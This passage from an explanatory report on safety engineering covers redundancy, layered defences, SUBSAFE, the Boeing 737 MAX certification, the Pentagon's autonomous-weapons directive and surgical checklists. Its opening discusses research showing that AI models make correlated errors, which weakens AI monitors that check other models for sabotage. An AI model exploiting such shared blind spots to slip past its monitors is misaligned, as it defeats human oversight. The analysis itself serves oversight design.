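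In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Part of the gap may exist because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI checkers just as the checkers' mistakes become more alike.

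These experiments tested how models answer questions, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller when one model monitors another for sabotage. They are still strong evidence against multiplying two AI models' error rates to estimate how often both fail, and they fit OpenAI's finding that safeguards must be independent of each other.

### Layers of defence

Most organisations combine different kinds of safeguards, such as an alarm, a trained operator and an automatic shutdown. The British psychologist James Reason pictured these as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move over time, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are mistakes by people at the controls, while others are weaknesses, such as poor training or a badly designed panel, that managers and designers may have created years before.

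The Swiss cheese model, which depicts safeguards as layers with holes, explains why organisations can make many mistakes without an accident, and why investigators should look beyond the last person who made one. It is misleading if it suggests that the layers fail independently. If four independent layers each stop 90 per cent of errors, one error in 10,000 gets through. But if the site is short of staff on one day in 100, and each layer stops only half the errors on those days, about one error in 1,400 gets through, seven times as many. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still stop nearly 90 per cent of errors overall.

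Reason's emphasis on management explains how several safeguards can fail together, since one budget cut can weaken training, maintenance and supervision. On the Nimrod, the belief that the aircraft was already safe weakened both the manufacturer's hazard analysis and the independent adviser's check of it.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow and Sagan go further and argue that an extra safeguard can itself cause an accident. It can add an unplanned interaction, hide a fault, or encourage people to rely on each other.

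A safeguard can add an interaction that causes an accident. In 1966, part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of coolant. The plate was one of several that the builders had added at the bottom of the reactor as protection in case fuel melted.

In 2001 an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed, failed in a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. The navigation unit had others, so it stopped using the faulty one and the aircraft stayed in service. A second accelerometer failed in 2005 on a flight from Perth. Australian investigators found that a software error then let the unit use readings from the accelerometer that had failed in 2001. The aircraft pitched up and slowed until the stall warning sounded, but the crew regained control and landed safely.

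**Reliance on others.** In 1994 two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot thought the helicopters were Iraqi and asked the second pilot to confirm this. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that the second pilot had no clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

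The Fermi plate is the clearest of the three cases, because the meltdown would not have happened without it. The helicopter case is less certain. The second pilot's check failed, but having that check made matters worse only if the lead pilot would have looked more carefully without it, which nobody can know.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, described three possible problems with proposals to add guards at US nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each guard may do less because they expect the others to act, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and any new guard might help an attacker. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a simulation that supported two of these three ideas, but he used the ideas to build it, so it is better evidence that they are coherent than that they are true. Bunn, in *Thinking About How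 Many Guards Will Do the Job*, found some evidence of harmful side effects at US plants. He argued that this is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but that adding more could still bring substantial benefits.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a plant has a yearly accident risk of one in 1,000, and each safeguard halves the remaining risk but adds a yearly risk of one in 10,000 by causing accidents of its own. The first safeguard removes a risk of one in 2,000, the second one in 4,000 and the third one in 8,000, so all three are worth having. The fourth removes only one in 16,000, which is less than the risk it adds. Perrow's objection therefore becomes stronger with each safeguard added.

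### Engines and flight controls

Airliners are the best evidence that redundancy works. A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, and US rules for flights up to three hours from an airport aim for no more than about two engine shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours. At that rate, one of the two engines would stop on about one ten-hour flight in 2,500. If the failures are independent, the other engine would also stop during a three-hour diversion in about one in 17,000 of those cases, or on about one flight in 42 million.

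Shared causes are a much greater threat to backup components than coincidental failures. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet before it took off from Miami. All three engines stopped, but the crew restarted one and landed. US rules for long routes now generally keep airlines from doing the same work on both engines of a twin-engine jet during one maintenance visit.

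Flight controls may also compare redundant parts with each other. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs on different processors controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and backup procedures let the crew continue and land safely. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling in Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Comparison needs at least two sources of information, but the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software relied on a single sensor.

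Even in aviation, redundancy fails when its designers miss a cause that can make all the backups fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Backups work well in aircraft partly for physical reasons. Engines wear out at different times, a stopped engine is hard to overlook, and the remaining one is enough to reach an airport. Manufacturers can also use decades of records to learn what makes engines fail together. Some systems can safely stop when there is a fault, as when a flap system disconnects or a stock exchange halts trading, but an interceptor that stops when its programs disagree lets the missile through.

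A driverless car has some of these advantages. It can carry spare brakes and sensors, and on a quiet street it can usually stop if the sensors disagree. But a second copy of its driving software will misread a scene in the same way as the first. A different program may make the same mistake if its developers trained it on similar data, and comparing the two programs' outputs won't reveal an error they share.

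## Approval before deployment

Hazard lists, test results and backup systems are evidence for deciding whether to deploy a system. An approval process determines who examines that evidence, how much of it the builder must produce, and who can refuse approval. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons differ greatly on all three.

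| | SUBSAFE | Boeing 737 MAX | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Navy engineers and auditors outside the submarine project | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through Boeing employees | Three senior Pentagon officials |
| **Evidence** | Verifiable records for every part that keeps the sea out | Boeing's safety assessments, which relied on assumptions about pilots | Test plans before development, test results before use |
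| **Who can refuse** | The engineers, whom the project manager can't overrule | The FAA, but key staff did not know how the design had changed | Any of the three officials, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| **What happened** | No certified submarine has sunk at sea | Two crashes and 346 deaths | No publicly known review |

### SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings think that an electrical failure came before any flooding.

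Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the *Thresher*'s last overhaul to the House Science Committee in 2003. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test as many as it could without delaying the ship. It tested 145 joints and found 14 per cent below standard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

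The Navy set up SUBSAFE that December. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in, such as the hull, the pipes open to sea pressure and the ballast system. It does not cover weapons or navigation, and a separate organisation handles reactor safety.

For every part inside that boundary, the shipyard must hold what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a statement of fact based on a measurement, observation or test that someone else can verify. The records cover the material, the work and the inspections. Without them the Navy won't certify the part, even if it is well made. Applying this strict standard to everything on board would be an enormous burden, so the narrow scope helps make it workable.

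The Navy also divides authority over the decision. A project manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate group of engineers sets the technical requirements, and a third group checks compliance. If a part doesn't meet a requirement, the manager may choose only among solutions that the engineers consider safe. Auditors examine each submarine's records before its sea trials. They also audit shipyards, contractors and the programme's own headquarters. Later work on a certified part reopens its certification, so the shipyard has to produce the evidence again.

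Sullivan told the committee that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one at sea since then, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy believes SUBSAFE would not have saved it, but the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

These totals exaggerate the programme's effect. Only three of the 16 submarines sank between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, and two of those had causes that the programme doesn't address: the *Cochino* caught fire in 1949, and the *Stickleback* collided with a surface ship in 1958. That leaves one relevant loss in about 18 years. At that rate, the Navy could have expected three or four more in the 63 years since, with only a 3 per cent chance of none. But a single loss is a poor basis for estimating a rate,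 and allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance of no further losses to about 22 per cent.

Other changes after the *Thresher* sank also helped. The U.S. Navy improved the emergency ballast system and changed reactor procedures so that crews could restore power faster. Britain's Royal Navy, which has a smaller fleet, has lost no submarine at sea since HMS *Affray* in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began.

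The defects that inspections look for are better evidence of SUBSAFE's effect than the number of sinkings. If one joint in seven is defective, finding and replacing the bad ones removes a known route to disaster. SUBSAFE has probably reduced the risk of fatal flooding a great deal, though nobody can say by how much. The submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the boat to the surface. The collision was a navigation failure, which SUBSAFE was never meant to prevent. SUBSAFE does not prevent arson either, and the Navy lost the *Miami* to a fire set in a shipyard in 2012.

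Even record requirements as strict as SUBSAFE's work only if the records are honest. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for submarine steel from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test cards. Prosecutors said that the false results covered about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy, but they didn't allege that any hull had failed.

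### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the pilot's controls feel too light as the nose rose. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, so MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

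Boeing's first design for MCAS was much weaker than the final one. It was meant for high-speed manoeuvres, acted only when both the nose angle and the load on the aircraft were high, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the load is no longer a useful signal, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could now trigger a movement about four times as large. If the pilot corrected it and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

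Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee examined Boeing's hazard assessment in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a category well below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly within about three seconds. US rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond more slowly, it would have had to protect MCAS against the failure of one sensor.

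Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found another weakness in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that might cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots had faced one clear problem, but the pilots on these flights had to work out which of several alarms mattered, as the operators at Three Mile Island had.

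The FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in this unit. Delegation makes practical sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. But these employees depend on Boeing for their careers, and the House committee cites a 2016 company survey in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

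The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across separate documents and not updated all of them as the design changed. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have examined the system more closely if they had fully understood it. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

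Pilots knew even less, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Prosecutors charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

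Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for when the stabilizer on the tail moves without a command, which includes switching off its electric motor. The order did not name MCAS. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a software correction, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA judged that the reminder reduced the risk enough for airlines to keep flying the MAX while Boeing changed the software.

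The estimate of 15 crashes assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX had already had one in roughly 150 aircraft-years. One crash can't establish a rate, but one this early strongly suggested that the estimate was too low.

The analysis also assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. By then, two Lion Air crews had faced it on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The first landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them diagnose the fault, and the second crashed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts is about 2 per cent.

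The Ethiopian crew had a warning that the Lion Air crew never received. They switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and most other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and kept it on the ground for 20 months. In the corrected design, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a high nose angle, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the controls.

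In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical new features. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The changes address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they still leave much of the checking to Boeing employees. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing employees who act for the FAA could still face retaliation.

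SUBSAFE would have treated the change to MCAS as new work that reopened the certification. In the MAX programme, Boeing had to recognise that the change was important and tell the right people at the FAA, but its schedule and sales promises gave it reasons not to.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense adopted a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A programme may need approval from senior officials before it develops or uses such a weapon, in addition to the department's usual tests and legal checks.

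A weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design would allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Before fielding, reviewers look for results from realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

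A commander may meet the requirement for human judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, explains that the requirement doesn't mean a person has to be "in the loop", approving each attack.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate either. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapons developer can't know in advance what three officials will find acceptable, whereas a shipyard can check a pipe joint against a written standard before an auditor arrives. Some flexibility makes sense, because a mine-hunting boat and an armed drone carry very different risks, but it also lets reviewers accept more risk when they badly want the weapon.

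Modified weapons need another senior review if their algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule would cover a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS but, as with the MAX, it depends on someone recognising that a change is substantial and reporting it.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

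- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The supervised defensive weapons are exempt only if they target equipment, not people. These weapons include air defences such as Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. All exempt weapons must still undergo testing, and officials must record why the exemption applies.

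The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. An armed robot carrying supplies, for example, might fire at a tank formation without senior approval, because the tanks count as equipment even though they have people inside.

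The 2023 revision also allowed the human supervisor of a defensive system to work remotely over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that the weapon could still fire if the connection failed. This is debatable, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that its supervisor can't reach no longer fits that definition well, but the directive doesn't specify what the weapon should do when the connection fails.

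The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a machine, so a drone may not need senior review even if it could choose targets by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, made by the US company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. Commanders can't lawfully switch such a drone to autonomous use without the approval that the directive requires. But a setting or an order may be all that prevents the switch, and a review of the semi-autonomous version would not necessarily have tested how the drone behaves without that restriction.

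Just Security also discusses how precisely an operator must select a group of targets. The directive excludes a general class, such as every tank of one model, but allows "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A commander might send a swarm of drones against a formation that scatters before they arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it isn't clear that they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

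The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) regards this as a significant loophole. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the military can't use it to skip tests. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require a full review once the emergency is over.

### What is known of its use

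In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no programme had met the conditions for review, or officials had used exemptions or waivers. Officials later declined repeatedly to tell DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, whether they had approved any autonomous weapon.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Congress has since required the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. These reports go to lawmakers, so the public still can't tell how often officials have held a review or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced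 the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would go further by writing review and verification requirements into law.

The Navy's record allows at least a rough comparison of submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE, but no such comparison is possible for the directive. Nobody outside the government can show that it has prevented an accident or that the senior review has delayed a useful weapon.

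### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or changed the directive without publishing it. If it changed the directive, the law requires it to tell the defence committees.

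The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct, so it is unclear how much of the senior review should remain.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. In the doctrine, the military foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

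### The case for faster fielding

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting is dangerous too. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told a Senate hearing that the policy "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried at the same hearing that policy was lagging behind the weapons. Military Times reports that the administration was then requesting $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million.

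Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and a six-month review has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people. The delay would lead to 12 deaths and the review would prevent 0.5 deaths on average, so it is better to field the system at once. If the fault could bring down airliners and kill 1,000 people, the same review would prevent 50 deaths on average, and the delay would be worthwhile. Rapid deployment is therefore easier to justify for a short-range weapon at a remote base than for one that can reach a busy airport.

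*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. The paper weakens this point by adding that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, although Russia has come closest. It mainly recommends that the US military build and field software that can coordinate drones from any manufacturer. It also recommends that the military start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises. The directive already allows such experiments, since tests and exercises don't count as fielding and early research needs no senior approval.

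CSIS also wants to widen the directive to cover software that combines sensor reports, chooses targets and assigns drones to them. Such software may make the important decision before any weapon is in the air, and CSIS would treat it as an autonomous weapon in its own right. This would close a gap in reviews of individual drones, which could find that each drone reliably hits the target it receives but miss a fault in the software that sends the wrong target to hundreds of them.

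### Gallego's objections

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on US troops, allies and civilians, and doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse those risks. He asked six questions, including how the department would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

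Gallego also warned that, beyond the immediate casualties, an accident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately, for example by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into firing on civilians. Ordinary tests would offer little protection against an adversary who looks for the rare conditions in which the weapon fails. Gallego gave no example of such an attack, but his argument is a good reason to keep the directive's requirement for tests against an adaptive enemy, even if officials shorten other parts of the process.

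His complaint about the deadline is weaker on its own, because officials had known for years about gaps in the directive, and three months is enough time to clarify a definition or put a time limit on waivers. Working out which tests the military can safely drop is much harder to do in that time.

### Who has to justify the decision

Hegseth's 28 September memorandum on defences against drones is the clearest example of how the department wants approval to work. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memorandum doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, and it covers many systems that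 are not autonomous.

Under SUBSAFE, a missing record is enough to withhold certification, and the shipyard must provide the record. Under the drone memorandum, a reviewer who refuses approval must defend the refusal in writing. That discourages needless delay, but it also makes approval the easier choice for a reviewer who has doubts but can't yet prove them. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals too would hold both decisions to the same standard.

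The memorandum also bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible, since repeating an identical review would add little, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a material change. Boeing could describe the later version of MCAS as the same function with a wider range, even though it had lost one of its two triggers and become four times as powerful.

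Hegseth has since begun Project Agincourt, a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the project's leaders say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

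Performance in combat is good evidence of whether a weapon hits its targets and may expose problems that a test range would miss, but it is poor evidence about rare failures, such as an attack on the wrong people. The directive counts even a prototype as fielded once it enters operational use, so a non-exempt autonomous weapon would need senior approval or a waiver before its first combat trial.

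## Operating procedures and how practice departs from them

An operating procedure is a written instruction for the people who run a system every day once officials have approved it. It sets out the steps, their order and who checks them.

Procedures record what an organisation has learned. In October 1935 a new Boeing bomber crashed on take-off in Ohio because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the tail controls. Army pilots then wrote checklists so that later crews wouldn't have to rely on memory when they were busy or frightened. Procedures also make people predictable to each other, as when a driver goes through a green light trusting that drivers on the other road will stop. They can also catch mistakes. In 2012 a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital missed one of its eight servers during a software release, and the firm had no written procedure for checking the work.

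### The surgical checklist

Researchers can measure whether a procedure prevents harm only when people repeat the task often and the harm is common enough to count, as is the case in surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges.

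Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a surgical safety checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*). Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison across Ontario and found no significant change (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Norway, with mixed results (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*).

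| Study | Hospitals | Operations without and with the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

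Results from individual hospitals in the WHO study suggest more than one explanation for the improvement. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. At a hospital in a richer country, staff already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients. That share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better teamwork might be the reason, since the checklist also introduced team briefings. But staff may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these effects.

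The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death with the checklist runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. The checklist is therefore very unlikely to have halved deaths, but it may have reduced them modestly.

### Why the studies disagree

Supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario adopted it. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor, Richard Reznick and two colleagues objected that hospitals reported their own compliance without an audit, that some surgeons were dismissive of the list, and that the researchers measured results too early. Taylor and Reznick had led the Toronto part of the WHO study. The complaint about timing is weak, because Urbach and colleagues waited three months after each hospital adopted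 the list before measuring results, while Haynes and colleagues started in the first week of use and still found a large effect.

Taylor and his colleagues also calculate, "with a 93% confidence level", that about 70 people died in Ontario because surgeons had not used the checklist. They base this on a p value of 0.07, which means that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7 per cent of the time. That does not make it 93 per cent likely that the checklist saves lives.

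In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) answered that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit. The reported halving of deaths was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. They also pointed out that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only completed checklists will make the checklist look more effective than it is. This last point doesn't explain the WHO result, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients whether or not staff had completed every step.

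In a Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues, five surgical departments adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so that the departments still waiting could be used to detect any general improvement over time. The main comparison left out 820 operations in which staff had skipped all or part of the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises this exclusion, but including those operations only reduces the drop in the complication rate from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The review also objects that the kinds of surgery differed between the two groups, and orthopaedic cases did rise from 33 to 55 per cent of the total. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this difference, and the improvement remained.

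Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later analysed one of the Norwegian hospitals in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*. They report that infections fell by half, from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent, while the share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose only from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent. Studies cited by Haynes and colleagues found that well-timed antibiotics prevent 33 to 88 per cent of wound infections. Even at 88 per cent, the extra antibiotics would have reduced infections by only about 15 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

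Video recordings suggest that hospitals overstate their compliance with surgical safety checklists. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, studied 212 blood-vessel procedures at one centre. Teams reported completing 95.5 per cent of the items due before the first cut, but the videos showed them completing only 46.8 per cent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the check. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) found a similar gap in 45 gynaecological operations, with 89 per cent of items recorded as done and 47 per cent observed. These videos are a good reason to doubt the compliance of at least 98 per cent that Ontario's hospitals reported after June 2010.

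Poor compliance probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since staff in the WHO study completed all six tracked steps for only 57 per cent of patients after adopting the checklist. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that pooled earlier studies and found deaths about a quarter lower with the checklist. He rated confidence in all three "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and how they allowed for unpublished studies. Most of the underlying studies were also observational, which is another reason for caution. The checklist probably saves some lives, especially where staff had often missed basic steps, but a hospital that already performs those steps should not expect its death rate to halve.

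### The Black Hawk shootdown

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, examined how departures from procedure build up. His case was an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US fighter pilots shot down US Army Black Hawk helicopters that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for tracking every aircraft in the zone. The operation had by then run for about three years, and the people involved had changed several of its rules in practice.

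| Written rule | Usual practice | Why it seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before any other aircraft enters | Army helicopters often flew in first | Their work began at a base just inside the zone |
| Aircraft change to the zone's radio frequency when they enter | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft outside it | The base was so close to the border that changing seemed unnecessary |
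| The radar crew tracks every aircraft in the zone | The crew paid little attention to helicopters | They flew low and kept disappearing behind mountains |

The helicopters were also sending the wrong identification code for the zone, apparently because nobody had told the Army crews that the zone had its own code. On the morning of the accident, the helicopters entered the zone before the fighters, and their crews could not hear the fighters on the radio. The lead fighter pilot twice reported a radar contact to the AWACS crew, and nobody told him that it was friendly.

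Snook calls this gradual separation of daily practice from written procedure "practical drift." Planners had written the rules for the rare day when fighters and helicopters would meet. On most days the two groups worked apart, so each could simplify its own job without visible harm. When they did meet, each group still expected the other to follow the written rules.

Snook explains well why nobody warned the fighter pilots. But almost every workplace departs from some of its rules, so neither his study of one accident nor Ding's cases of military software can show how much such drift usually raises the risk of an accident.

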